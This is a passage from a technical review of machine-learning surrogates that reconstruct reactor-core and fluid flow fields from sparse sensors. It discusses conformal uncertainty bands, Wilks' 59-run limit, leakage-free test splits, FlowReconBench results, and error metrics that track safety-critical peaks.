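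The 90% is an average over the sets of held-out cases that the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a band that is too narrow, and the same band is used for every later prediction. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, calculated that with 100 held-out cases, about 46% of bands have true coverage below 90%, and about 10% fall below 86%. They propose using a higher-ranked error, so that coverage reaches a chosen minimum with a chosen confidence. With 99 cases, taking the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage with more than 95% confidence.

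The basic band has the same width for every case, however difficult. A common remedy is to divide each held-out error by a predicted error, find the 90th smallest ratio and multiply it by the predicted error for the new case. Wu and colleagues found in their artificial test that the basic band was too wide at the edges of the range and too narrow in the middle. Scaling the band this way helped, but the improvement depended on the model used to predict the errors. Decision trees predicted the errors better than a neural network did.

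*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) reports 89.1% coverage against a target of 90% for a Fourier neural operator applied to steady heat conduction. Earlier studies had already used split conformal prediction for such surrogates, although the paper presents its use as the first.

### Covering a point or a whole field

If the band at each point has a 90% chance of containing the true value there, the chance that the bands contain the whole true field is lower. If a core had ten regions with independent errors, all ten true values would lie inside their bands in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases. Errors in neighbouring assemblies are usually correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 90%.

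To make the band wide enough for every point in the field at once, the engineer records only the largest error in each held-out case and takes the 90th smallest of those 99 values. First dividing each error by the typical error at that point keeps the band from being needlessly wide where the network is accurate.

Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, use the fact that errors at different points are correlated. They write the surrogate's error as a mixture of patterns, much as POD does for a flow, and set limits on the amplitudes. They tested this on surrogates for three equations, including the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. With a 90% target, their sets contained the whole true field in 87% to 91% of test cases. In one of the tests, with 500 calibration cases and 503 test cases, chance would typically shift the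 result by about 2 percentage points. The sets were much smaller than a band based on the largest scaled error, for about the same coverage.

### Why an accident breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any held-out case would not change the probabilities. Suppose all 99 held-out cases come from normal operation and a coolant pump then fails. The network may now be wrong by 10 kilograms per second, but the calculation does not detect the drop in coverage, and the band stays at plus or minus 4 because its width depends only on the held-out cases.

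Snapshots from one simulation don't count as separate cases either. If an engineer takes 100 snapshots from each of ten simulated accidents, the errors within each accident are likely to be similar, so the sample is closer to ten cases than to 1,000. Treating each simulation as one case avoids this problem.

In *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026) calibrated surrogates at one time and tested them at later times to see what happens when conditions drift. They used simulated equations and measurements of heated plates, fluorescent dye and the temperature of Lake Maggiore. The target was 90% coverage, and a case counted as covered only if every point was inside the band. Standard conformal prediction met the target in some settings but fell short after small changes to the equation or the time of the test. This weakness can be hard to see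 in problems where differences fade with time, because the errors shrink too.

Only one method consistently met the target. It weights each held-out case by the probability of its input under the new conditions divided by the probability under the old ones. If the new conditions are too unusual, the band becomes infinite. For example, with 99 held-out cases of weight 1 and a 90% target, this happens when the new case has a weight above 11, because its share of the total weight then exceeds 10%. The engineer then at least knows that the held-out cases provide no usable limit.

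The weighted method has a formal guarantee only for linear equations with suitable starting conditions, so it does not cover turbulent coolant flow. The method also requires the probabilities of the new conditions, which nobody knows for an unexpected accident. Stiller and colleagues recommend calibrating only the part of the field that matters, because a fine grid makes even a slight drift much harder to correct.

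For a foreseeable accident, engineers can simulate many versions and calibrate a separate band. A 90% band needs at least nine cases, and with exactly nine, the largest error among them sets its width. Operators can then choose the right band only if they know which accident is happening.

### The 59-run limit in nuclear safety analysis

Nuclear engineers already use a related method to bound the results of accident simulations. They run the simulation many times, drawing inputs at random from each input's uncertainty range, and each time record a result such as the highest temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. Samuel Wilks published the statistical basis in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

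The aim is to find a value that at least 95% of possible runs stay below. The largest result fails as a limit only if every run falls below the true 95th percentile. For N independent runs, the chance of that is 0.95ᴺ, so the confidence in the limit is

β = 1 − 0.95ᴺ

With 59 runs, β is 95.1%, and with 58 it is just under 95%. Analysts therefore run the simulation 59 times and use the largest result. Bounding the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

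Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, warn that repeating the analysis can give a higher limit. They drew 58 values from a known distribution and got a maximum of 45. The maximum exceeded 45 in 224 of 1,000 further samples of the same size. These results show how much the limit depends on chance, but they are consistent with the formula, because 949 of the new maxima were above the true 95th percentile of 27.7. An analyst who performed two sets of 59 runs and reported the lower maximum would reduce the confidence from 95.1% to 90.5%.

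The limit is often much higher than the percentile it bounds. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the formula on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got a limit of 2.313. Extra runs allow a tighter limit. With 93 runs, the second-largest result gives the same guarantee as the largest of 59. *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, a study from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, recommends hundreds of runs now that computing is cheaper.

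Wilks' formula also applies to a surrogate's errors. The largest error in 59 held-out cases bounds at least 95% of future errors with 95% confidence. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose this kind of guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction needs only 19 cases for a 95% band, because a new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of 20. But the confidence that such a band covers at least 95% of future cases is 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%.

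| | Split conformal, 99 cases | Wilks limit, 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | Error of the surrogate | Result of the simulation |
| Guarantee | A new case has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the band, averaged over possible held-out sets | At least 95% of possible runs fall below the limit, with 95% confidence |
| Main assumption | New cases resemble the held-out cases | The input ranges and probabilities are right |
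| No guarantee about | Coverage for a particular kind of case | How far the remaining runs exceed the limit |

A fast surrogate could replace the simulation in a Wilks analysis and make thousands of runs practical, but the limit would then apply to the surrogate's results. Suppose 95% of those results are below 1,000 °C, and the surrogate is more than 10 °C too low in at most 5% of cases. The two groups of exceptions might not overlap, so the analyst can conclude only that at least 90% of the simulation's results are below 1,010 °C.

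Checking several safety limits together raises the same problem as checking several points in a field. Showing separately that 95% of runs meet a temperature limit and 95% meet a pressure limit does not show that 95% meet both. Pál and Makai recommend counting the runs that satisfy every limit at once. If all 59 runs do, the 95% guarantee covers all the limits together.

Neither method fully accounts for errors in the simulation's physics. A Wilks analysis can include some of this error by varying uncertain quantities, such as the resistance of the fuel assemblies, but not the error from missing a vortex that the simulation never produces. A conformal band would include the simulation's error if the held-out cases were plant measurements, but operating plants have no such measurements of the flow through individual assemblies.

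## Comparing methods on flows they have not seen

An error on held-out simulations is hard to interpret without knowing how those simulations differ from the training data. The easiest way to split a dataset is at random. *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (2025) presents a random split, typically 80% for training and 20% for testing, as a way to imitate real-life conditions. This can work if every sample is a separate case. But if the samples are successive snapshots of one flow, almost every test snapshot has a near-copy in the training data. This data leakage can make a method look much better than it is.

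### Why shuffled snapshots make a test too easy

Tricard and colleagues measured the problem in simulated two-dimensional turbulence. Neighbouring stored frames had a correlation of 0.91. If all frames vary equally about an average of zero, copying one neighbour gives a relative L2 error of

√(2(1 − 0.91)) = 0.42

or 42%. Averaging the frames before and after a test frame gave 25.2%, without a single sensor reading. When tested on new runs with sensors at 1% of the points, the best neural network had an error of 27.3%. In a random 80/20 split, about 64% of test frames have both neighbours in the training set (0.8²), and 96% have at least one. A program that only looked up stored frames could therefore beat every network.

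The networks themselves benefited much less from leakage. On frames nearly identical to training frames, their errors fell by at most 1.2% more than those of interpolation, except for the Senseiver's, which fell by 5.5%. One likely reason is that the sensor positions changed at every training step, which makes it harder to memorise a link between readings and fields. Sensors in a plant are fixed, so a network trained for a single layout might memorise more.

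Leaving a time gap between training and test snapshots helps test a method on flow it has not seen. *Sparse flow reconstruction methods* (2024) describes filling in a flow between complete stored snapshots. The error was zero at the stored snapshots and largest halfway between them. It stopped growing once the gap between stored snapshots was longer than the time over which the flow stays correlated. But a periodic flow repeats however long the gap is, and snapshots from the same run still share operating conditions.

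*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets from many fields, found that random splits were adequate for typical data without a time order but hid leakage when samples were related by time, group or location. Stricter splits often leave less data for training, which can itself raise the error, so the study compared its time-ordered tests with shuffled tests that had equally small training sets.

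### Holding out runs, regions and conditions

Testing on whole runs left out of training shows whether a method works on a new run under familiar conditions. *Latent dynamics for reconstructing fine-scale PDE trajectories from coarse observations* (2026) uses ten simulated runs per equation, with seven for training, two for choosing the best version of the network and one for testing. It repeats this ten times so that each run is used for testing once. It averages the errors within each run, which gives ten test results instead of hundreds of related ones.

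A single large simulation can be split by location into training and test data. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) cuts a simulated channel into five columns, trains on three, validates on the fourth and tests on the fifth. It also splits the snapshots by time, so the test data come from a new place and a later period. It then tests the models at a Reynolds number of 5,200 after training them at 1,000.

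To test extrapolation, *3D Neural Operator-Based Flow Surrogates around 3D geometries* (2025) trains on the lowest 80% of its Reynolds numbers and tests on the rest. *AeroZoo* (2026) also holds out families of shapes and layouts of inlets and outlets. A fixed formula assigns each case to training or testing, so no case moves from one set to the other when the dataset grows.

The right way to split the data depends on what the model is for. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) covers networks that predict the heat flux at which cooling fails. The training data came from 24,320 measurements in single tubes, shuffled and split 90/5/5. This split tests predictions for tubes, and measurements from the same tube can appear in both the training and test sets. Reactors have bundles of rods, so the study also assesses the models on those.

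For a four-loop reactor, an engineer could hold out every simulation with a particular imbalance between the loops, or every simulation with one pump stopped. The same rule applies to the data used to choose settings. If those data contain near-copies of the test cases, the final score will overstate the method's accuracy on unseen flows.

### How FlowReconBench works

FlowReconBench, the comparison by Tricard and colleagues, uses a different split for each of its three flows.

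| Flow | Training data | Test data | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake behind a cylinder, 23,800 cells | Reynolds numbers 60, 100, 150 and 200 | Reynolds numbers 80 and 250 | Two velocity components at 238 cells |
| Two-dimensional turbulence, 65,536 points | 32 runs | 8 other runs | Vorticity (local rotation) at 655 points |
| Three-dimensional turbulence, 1.95 million points | Three cubes cut from a large simulation | A fourth cube | Two velocity components at 19,531 points |

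The sensors in the wake do not measure pressure, and those in the three-dimensional flow measure neither pressure nor the third velocity component. A second version of the wake test puts all the sensors on the cylinder's surface, where they also measure pressure.

The benchmark compares ten neural networks with five simple methods, though not every method can run on every flow. Each network has about 6.5 million weights, except one that keeps its published size of 118.9 million. All methods get the same data and almost always the same sensor positions.

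The splits are much stricter than shuffling, but they have weaknesses. The fourth cube shows the same instants as the training cubes and lies only 0.76 integral lengths from the nearest one (an integral length is roughly the size of the largest eddies), so some large structures may extend into both. Tricard and colleagues also chose the networks' settings on every other frame of the held-out data and scored the networks on the frames in between. They chose only a few settings this way, so the effect is probably small, but it favours the networks over the linear methods, whose settings came from training data.

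The wake test has 50 frames but only two new Reynolds numbers. Its confidence intervals treat the frames as separate samples, so they provide little information about how the ranking would change at other flow speeds.

### No method won on every flow

The table gives relative L2 errors for the main methods, and the surface test uses 128 sensor positions. Each three-dimensional column averages the errors for two quantities. Predicting the training average gives an error of 100%.

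| Method | Wake, sensors throughout | Wake, surface sensors | 2D turbulence | 3D, measured velocities | 3D, unmeasured quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-distance weighting | 71.2% | 213% | 53.0% | 18% | 100% |
| Gappy POD | 5.7% | 59.4% | 60.7% | 53% | 137% |
| Linear stochastic estimation | 4.3% | 33.6% | 51.4% | 66% | 109% |
| Senseiver | 13.4% | 10.1% | 46.5% | 37% | 104% |
| Fourier neural operator | 7.9% | 17.3% | 38.0% | 20% | 95% |
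| SiT-point | 7.3% | 9.1% | 29.3% | 18% | 93% |
| S3GM | Not run | Not run | 27.3% | 25% | 99% |
| Latent flow matching | Not run | Not run | 46.3% | 25% | 68% |

The last three are generative models. SiT-point works at individual points, S3GM is trained on complete fields and uses the readings only as guidance, and latent flow matching generates a compressed version of the field.

Linear stochastic estimation was the most accurate method on the wake with sensors throughout, even for the unmeasured pressure, where its error was 3.9%. Gappy POD came second, as expected from its low error floor and condition number.

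When the sensors were only on the surface, where their readings barely distinguish the modes, the networks had a large advantage over gappy POD. But a ridge penalty reduced gappy POD's error from 59.4% to 26.2%, so comparing the networks with the plain version would have exaggerated their advantage. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to solve fluid equations better than a standard numerical method, and found that 60 had compared their method with a weak baseline.

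In two-dimensional turbulence, every network beat interpolation. S3GM had the lowest error, about 2 percentage points below second-placed SiT-point. Retraining the other networks from new starting weights typically changed their errors by about 0.75 points, but SiT-point was trained only once, so the order of the top two is less certain than their lead over the rest.

In three-dimensional turbulence, inverse-distance weighting matched the best network on the measured velocities. Inverse-distance weighting took 0.68 seconds per field on an ordinary processor, while SiT-point took 149 seconds on a fast graphics processor, after 19 hours of training.

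Latent flow matching had the best average over all four quantities, 46.5%, although interpolation was clearly better on the two measured ones. A single overall score does not show that an engineer could lower the average to about 43% by using interpolation for those two and the network for the other two.

The number of sensors also changes the ranking. With only 65 sensors in the two-dimensional flow, no method got its error below 80%. With 6,554, the error fell to 1.3% for S3GM and 5.0% for SiT-point, compared with 20.8% for interpolation. The Senseiver and latent flow matching fell behind interpolation at that density, probably because they compress the readings into a summary or grid too coarse to hold all the detail.

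### Where the errors were largest

Errors grow with distance from the sensors. In the two-dimensional flow, 655 randomly placed sensors left some points 20 grid cells from the nearest sensor. Arranging almost the same number in a regular lattice cut the largest distance to about 7 cells and the interpolation error from 54.5% to 45.1%. The task is therefore easier in studies that use evenly spaced readings than in studies that use the same number of scattered readings. When Tricard and colleagues removed a quarter of the sensors from one strip, the errors of S3GM and SiT-point rose by 71% and 64%.

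No method could locate eddies smaller than the sensor spacing. In the three-dimensional flow, the finest reconstructed structures had a correlation of at most 0.02 with the real ones. Some generative models still produced detail that looked convincing. At intermediate scales, latent flow matching kept 49% of the true energy but put eddies in the wrong places. Their correlation with the real ones was only 0.04, compared with 0.63 for interpolation.

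Unmeasured quantities are hard to reconstruct when the measured ones don't determine them. In the three-dimensional flow, latent flow matching had the lowest errors for both the third velocity component (71.0%) and pressure (64.3%). Using physics alone would not be more accurate. Even if the two measured components were known everywhere, the mass balance would give only the rate at which the third component changes along its own direction, not its average along each line. Setting that average to zero leaves an error of 79%. Calculating pressure from the complete velocity field, without knowing the pressure at the boundaries, leaves an error of 78%.

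Latent flow matching beat both figures with far fewer readings, so it must have used statistical patterns from the training cubes. Its advantage was mainly in the largest structures, which are also the most likely to extend from a training cube into the test cube. Testing it on a separate simulation would show how much of the advantage remains.

Errors also rise outside the training range. A Reynolds number of 80 lies between the training values, while 250 lies above them.

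| Method | Error at 80 | Error at 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear stochastic estimation | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Gappy POD | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| SiT-point | 3.8% | 10.8% |
| Fourier neural operator | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Senseiver | 11.8% | 15.0% |

SiT-point nearly matched linear stochastic estimation at a speed of 80, but its error grew by a factor of about 2.9 from 80 to 250, compared with 1.4 for the linear method. The Senseiver's error grew by an even smaller factor, but it was the least accurate of the five methods at both speeds.

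### Uncertainty bands that were too narrow

On the wake with sensors throughout, SiT-point's nominal 90% band contained the true value at only 40% of points. A well-calibrated ensemble of eight would have reached about 72%. With surface sensors, SiT-point's coverage was 37%. S3GM's coverage was much better in two-dimensional turbulence, at 75%.

Part of the shortfall arises because Tricard and colleagues chose the number of generation steps that gave the lowest error, which tends to favour narrow ensembles. In two-dimensional turbulence, increasing the steps of latent flow matching from 4 to 16 raised its error only from 46.4% to 46.8% but improved its spread-to-error ratio from 0.57 to 0.83. When the uncertainty is needed, a score that includes it, such as the CRPS, is a better basis for choosing the settings. Latent flow matching had a better CRPS than the Fourier neural operator in this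 flow, despite its larger error.

A simple way to correct the ensembles' spreads is to multiply them all by one factor calculated on held-out data. This worked in two-dimensional turbulence, where the test runs had the same conditions as the held-out data. On the wake, SiT-point needed a factor of 1.26 at a Reynolds number of 80 and 3.92 at 250. Using the factor from 80 at 250 would give a spread only about a third as wide as it should be. Calculating a separate factor for each condition would help, but it would have the same limits as using separate conformal bands for each accident.

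### Other benchmarks

FlowReconBench contains only simulated textbook cases. Tricard and colleagues tested sensor noise only in two-dimensional turbulence, where strong noise made S3GM fail completely on 3 of 50 frames and raised SiT-point's error by 39%. Every method worked from a single snapshot, so the benchmark does not cover networks such as SHRED that use a history of readings. *RealPDEBench* (2026) includes measured flows, but its task is forecasting.

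Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Rooftop Wind Field Reconstruction Using Sparse Sensors*, used measurements for both training and testing. They filmed particles in the air above a model building in a wind tunnel, which gave the velocity on a 15 by 15 grid for three wind directions. They tested on whole runs held out from training and compared three networks with kriging, which interpolates with weights based on how quickly the field varies with distance. The table gives the structural similarity (1 is a perfect match) with five sensors.

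| Training data | Test data | Kriging | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wind direction | The other two directions | 0.50 | 0.19–0.24 |
| One run from each direction | Other runs from all three | 0.42 | 0.53–0.55 |

The networks did better than kriging when they were trained on every wind direction and much worse when they were not. These results agree with the wake results but are stronger, and they come from real air. With 20 sensors, however, the networks had a lower mean squared error than kriging even in unfamiliar directions, though kriging still had the better structural similarity. The two rows of the table are not directly comparable, because kriging treats each snapshot separately and the drop in its score probably reflects the different test runs. Zhou and colleagues also made kriging match the noisy readings exactly, which puts it at a disadvantage.

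*Physical-Field Reconstruction from Sparse Observations* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with two diffusion models built on nearly the same network. One diffusion model received the readings during training, and the other used them only as guidance. As in FlowReconBench, no model was best on every problem, and the guided model was the most accurate for two-dimensional flow.

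The two studies found different effects of missing sensors. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues left a square patch without sensors in a problem where the task was to find the source of a smooth field. Error rose by 12.7 percentage points for the ordinary network and 24.7 for the diffusion model trained with readings, but only 1.0 for the guided model. In FlowReconBench, losing a strip of sensors hurt the guided S3GM about as much as SiT-point. The guided model's advantage may depend on the physics, because the three models tested by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also differed less in their flow problem. The guided model's good calibration in that flow problem, where its 90% bands covered 87% of true values, did not carry over to the smooth-field problem, where they covered only about 60%.

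Both studies compare each ensemble with a single true field. In *PosteriorBench*, Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the whole range of fields that fit the readings, using slow but reliable sampling methods. They tested eight methods on four problems, including flow through porous rock. In a problem about light passing through cloudy material, Monte Carlo dropout estimated the average field slightly better than a diffusion model did (errors of 15.5% and 16.1%), but its error in the spread was 85%, against 29% for the diffusion model. The two diffusion models that Yao and colleagues examined most closely generally understated the uncertainty. The review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) likewise recommends judging reconstructions by several measures.

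Engineers can also overfit a benchmark by trying many versions of a method and reporting the one with the best test score. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) proposes hidden test sets to prevent this. Price, Riva and colleagues (2026), in *CTF4Nuclear*, apply the idea to reactors, with an independent referee scoring the entries. Their first results are for a simulated molten-salt reactor and cover twelve tasks in forecasting and noise removal, each scored from −100 to 100.

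Only one method, based on a linear description of how the system changes over time, had a higher average than repeating the last observed state (71 against 63). An LSTM scored 50 and a DeepONet 37. The ranking depends partly on the benchmark's rule that failures count as −100. Reservoir computing, a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained, failed two tasks and averaged 57. On the ten it completed, it averaged 89, compared with 62 for repeating the last state.

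Price and colleagues have also defined a task in which a method has to reconstruct every field from a few readings of one field. This task is much closer to the problem in a reactor core, but they have not yet published any scores for it.

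## Measuring error where safety depends on it

Most of the scores in the previous section average the error over a whole field, but a reactor's safety margin depends on its worst spot, usually in the assembly where the coolant gets hottest. The average error can be small even when the estimate for that assembly is badly wrong.

### One wrong assembly out of 193

A typical four-loop core has 193 fuel assemblies. Suppose a network estimates that each one receives 88 kilograms of water per second. The estimate is exact for 192 of them, but the last one really receives 28% less, about 63.4 kilograms per second. The relative L2 error is

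24.6 ÷ √(192 × 88² + 63.4²) = 24.6 ÷ 1,221 = 2.0%

If one of N roughly equal values is wrong by a fraction δ, the score is about δ/√N. The same error therefore produces a lower score in a more detailed field, which makes it easier to miss. If the network estimates the flow at ten heights and the error occurs only at the bottom, N is 1,930 and the score falls to 0.6%.

Checking the total flow would not help either. The estimated total is only 0.15% too high, and plants can barely measure a 1% difference between loops.

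A heat balance shows what the error means for the coolant:

ΔT = Q/(ṁc)

Here ΔT is the temperature rise, Q the heating power of the assembly, ṁ its flow and c the specific heat of water. With Q = 17.6 megawatts and c = 5.7 kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin, the estimated flow gives a rise of 35 kelvin and the real flow gives 49. The real rise would be somewhat smaller than 49 kelvin, because water moves in from neighbouring assemblies and its specific heat increases as it warms. An engineer who saw only the 2% score would still have no reason to expect an error of this size.

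If the assembly received 28% more water than estimated, the score would again be 2.0%, but the temperature rise would be 27 kelvin, 8 kelvin less than estimated. A flow error of the same size therefore causes a larger temperature error when it is in the unsafe direction (14 kelvin) than when it is in the safe one.

### Error by region

An engineer can split the score by dividing the field into regions:

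E² = Σ s_R E_R²

E_R is the relative L2 error in region R, and s_R is the region's share of the sum of squared true values. Suppose a core has ten layers with about the same flow, so each layer's share is 0.1. If the error is 10% in the bottom layer, where Burnett and colleagues' network was least accurate, and 1% in the other nine, the overall error is √(0.1 × 0.10² + 0.9 × 0.01²) = 3.3%.

The shares can be much more uneven than this. In *Where the Error Lives*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the pressure in a box of fluid with a sliding lid and solid objects inside. The pressure is extreme where the lid meets the walls. These edges take up 1.5% of the fluid but account for 69% of the sum of squared pressures and 95% of the network's squared error. The table compares three predictions for object shapes that were not in the network's training data.

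| Prediction | Error in the whole field | Error near the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20.6% | 10.1% |
| Network with corrected edges | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| Pressure in an empty box | 8.9% | 43.9% |

The correction came from simulations of an empty box, so it contained no information about the objects. It reduced the overall error by almost two-thirds but left the error at the pressure peaks around the objects unchanged at 8.4%. Using the pressure in an empty box alone also gave a lower overall error than the original network, but its error near the objects was more than four times as large. Someone who needed the pressure around an object would therefore pick the wrong method if they chose by overall error.

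### Error by quantity

A network can estimate one quantity well and another badly from the same readings. In a simulated jet of warm water, *Data-driven modeling for flow reconstruction from sparse temperature measurements* estimated temperature and velocity from a grid of thermometers. Its relative L2 errors, converted from the reported results, were about 0.6% for temperature and 41% for velocity. The temperatures alone did not show how fast the jet was. Adding one velocity reading at the nozzle reduced the velocity error to about 2.3%. A low temperature error in a reactor core is therefore weak evidence that the velocity estimate is accurate.

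The same problem appears in other areas of engineering. *Component-Level Evaluation of Adaptive PINN Training for CFD-Oriented Crystal Growth Simulation* (2026) reports temperature errors of 5.6% to 9.6% for its CFD surrogates and much larger errors for some velocity components. It recommends measuring the error separately for each field.

Velocity error should be measured separately for each component. *SCoReT* (Gangadhar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the flow over a rough plate as it became turbulent. The study divided the flow into 77 parallel planes and trained a network on complete data from 11 planes in the middle. The network received readings from the other planes but was not trained on their full flow. The table gives relative L2 errors, converted from the paper's squared errors, for one moment in the training period, with readings at every eighth point in two directions.

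| Where | Along the plate | Away from the plate | Across the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training plane | 1.7% | 21% | 18% |
| One plane outside the training region | 5.4% | 45% | 56% |
| All 77 planes | 7.6% | 74% | 83% |

The velocity component along the plate is much larger than the other two, so it would dominate a combined error score. In a reactor core, the weak sideways flow evens out differences between assemblies, so its error should be reported separately.

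The errors also grew outside the training planes, most sharply towards one edge of the flow. Every plane had the same density of readings, so missing sensors can't explain the increase. The errors stayed low across most planes when there were readings at every fourth point. Gangadhar and colleagues smoothed both the true and the reconstructed flow before comparing them, so the errors in the original fields may be larger.

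They also trained a network on the sparse readings and the equations of fluid motion, without complete velocity fields inside the region. Its errors varied less from plane to plane, but they were large everywhere. For the flow across the plate, the error was 67% on the same training plane and 79% over all 77 planes.

### The largest error

Noisy readings caused large local errors in Gong and colleagues' reactor network. To address this, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) added noise and shifted sensor positions to the training data in *A Noise and Vibration Tolerant ResNet for Field Reconstruction with Sparse Sensors*. With 5% noise, their network's relative L2 error was within 1% and its maximum error was below 5%, compared with 6.2% and 31.6% for Gong and colleagues' network. Training with noise probably helped, but the network's design also changed. *Neural-Network-Augmented Empirical Interpolation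 Method for Field Reconstruction with Noise and Vibration Tolerance* (Li, Gong and Xu, 2026) describes the newer network as a combination of Voronoi cells and a residual network, in which layers add corrections to their input.

Both of the newer figures are averages over the test cases. If the maximum error were 3% in 90 cases and 23% in the other 10, the average maximum would still be 5%. A reviewer should ask for the largest error in any case as well as the average.

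The largest error also depends on how many cases the engineer tests, since each additional case can only raise it or leave it unchanged. For surrogates of chemical reactions in gas, *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) found that the largest error was typically two to more than ten times the 99th percentile, and describes the maximum as statistically unstable. Reporting the maximum, the 99th percentile and the number of cases makes it easier to tell a single outlier from a common problem.

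An average over cases can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*, Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026) predicted the flow around 37 nose shapes for vehicles flying at many times the speed of sound. They tested on each shape after leaving it out of training. Four of the shapes lay at the ends of a training range, and for these a simple interpolation method had an average pressure error of 106%. One shape's error of 375% raised that average, and the median was 23%. Their network's largest pressure error on the same four shapes was 9%, although interpolation was slightly more accurate inside the range. Averaging over all 37 shapes would have hidden this difference between the ends of the range and its interior.

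### The hottest point

Local temperature peaks matter especially in a molten-salt fast reactor, where the fuel circulates in liquid salt. Small regions of the salt can exceed 1,000 kelvin, which stresses the vessel wall and makes direct measurement difficult. In *Convolutional Neural Network–Aided Temperature Field Reconstruction*, Leite, Merzari and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find these peaks from measurements at the boundaries of the flow. They report that it reproduced the peaks well in simulations with powers and flow rates inside the training range.

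A relative L2 error would be a poor test of such a network. Suppose the salt is at 950 kelvin except in 2% of the volume, where it is at 1,100. If the network estimates 1,000 kelvin there and is exact everywhere else, the relative L2 error is only 1.5%, although the network underestimates the peak's height above the surrounding temperature by two-thirds.

*Towards Structure-Aware Surrogate Modeling* (2026), a study of stress in the knee, calls this common fault "peak-shaving". Besides the average error, it measures the error in the peak value, the error at the 95th percentile and the distance between the true and predicted hot spots. All three measures work as well for temperature as for stress.

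The error in the peak value can differ from the error at the location of the true peak. Suppose the hottest water in a core leaves assembly A at 340 °C, but the network estimates 330 °C there and its highest estimate is 339 °C, at assembly B. The estimated peak is 1 kelvin too low, while the estimate for assembly A is 10 kelvin too low. The estimated peak may be enough to decide whether to reduce power, but an inspector using the estimates to look for damaged fuel would start with the wrong assembly.

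### The direction of the error

Overstating the flow is the unsafe error for cooling, because the real coolant is hotter than the estimate. Understating it can be the unsafe error when the concern is vibration or the force of the water lifting an assembly. The engineer should therefore state which direction of error is unsafe for each quantity.

The average signed error can hide errors in individual assemblies. Suppose three assemblies receive 80, 100 and 120 kilograms of water per second, and the network estimates 90, 100 and 110. The average error is zero, but the estimate for the assembly with the least water is 10 kilograms per second too high. Training on squared error encourages this pattern because it favours estimates close to the average. A table of errors should include the signed error for the assembly with the lowest true flow and the largest overestimate in any assembly.

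Errors with the same sign also add up when summed over a surface or volume. Shukla and colleagues point out that this often happens near a wall, where a network may consistently overestimate or underestimate how steeply velocity and temperature change. Gangadhar and colleagues found a consistent error in the amount of vortex motion. At the time shown in the table above, strong vortices filled 14.3% of the true flow, but only 12.6% of the flow from the network trained on complete data and 8.6% from the one trained with equations.

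### Errors that change with time

Lo Verso, Introini and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate models for nuclear fusion with parametric Shallow Recurrent Decoder Networks*, tested SHRED on magnetohydrodynamic flow, the motion of an electrically conducting fluid in a magnetic field. Some fusion reactors would surround the plasma with a liquid mixture of lead and lithium, and the magnetic field would suppress eddies in the liquid. The researchers simulated this liquid metal flowing through a stepped channel at 19 magnetic field strengths. SHRED estimated temperature, velocity and pressure throughout the channel from temperatures at three points.

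For a strong field absent from SHRED's training data, the errors settled at about 2% for velocity, pressure and temperature. For a weak field, the errors grew during the three simulated seconds to nearly 6% for velocity and pressure and 3% for temperature. The time-averaged errors, all below 3% in both tests, do not show this growth. The flow in the weak field was still changing when the simulation stopped, so the errors might have kept rising. The largest errors were behind the steps, where the flow is most complicated.

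These figures are for the average output of 30 networks, each with its own three randomly placed sensors. A real installation with three sensors could use only one such network. The 30 outputs differed little, so a single network may be only slightly less accurate, but the error of a typical one would be a fairer figure.

In a reactor accident, a surrogate's error matters most when the safety margin is smallest. An engineer can report the error then, as well as at the start and end of the accident.

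### When the error is mostly timing

Water flowing across a row of tubes sheds vortices from alternate sides. *Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD* predicted this motion in two dimensions for the helical-coil steam generator of SMART, a small Korean reactor. The networks were forward surrogates, which started from a complete flow field and used no sensor data. The training simulations had inlet speeds between 0.1 and 0.6 metres per second, and the tests used 0.4 and 0.7. The table compares a Fourier neural operator with a DeepONet that works on a compressed version of the flow. Each cell gives the error at 0.4, then at 0.7.

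| Network | Velocity | Pressure | Pressure drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 8.7%, 11.7% | 14.8%, 26.7% | 1.2%, 2.3% |
| Fourier neural operator | 7.5%, 7.9% | 13.0%, 14.5% | 0.9%, 2.7% |

The Fourier neural operator had lower velocity and pressure errors, but its output showed only the average flow, without vortices. The DeepONet reproduced the vortices but often had them in the wrong place at a given moment.

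A simple wave shows why the score favours leaving them out. If the velocity at a point oscillates regularly and the estimate has the right size but lags by an angle φ, where a full cycle is 360°, its error relative to the oscillation is

2 sin(φ/2)

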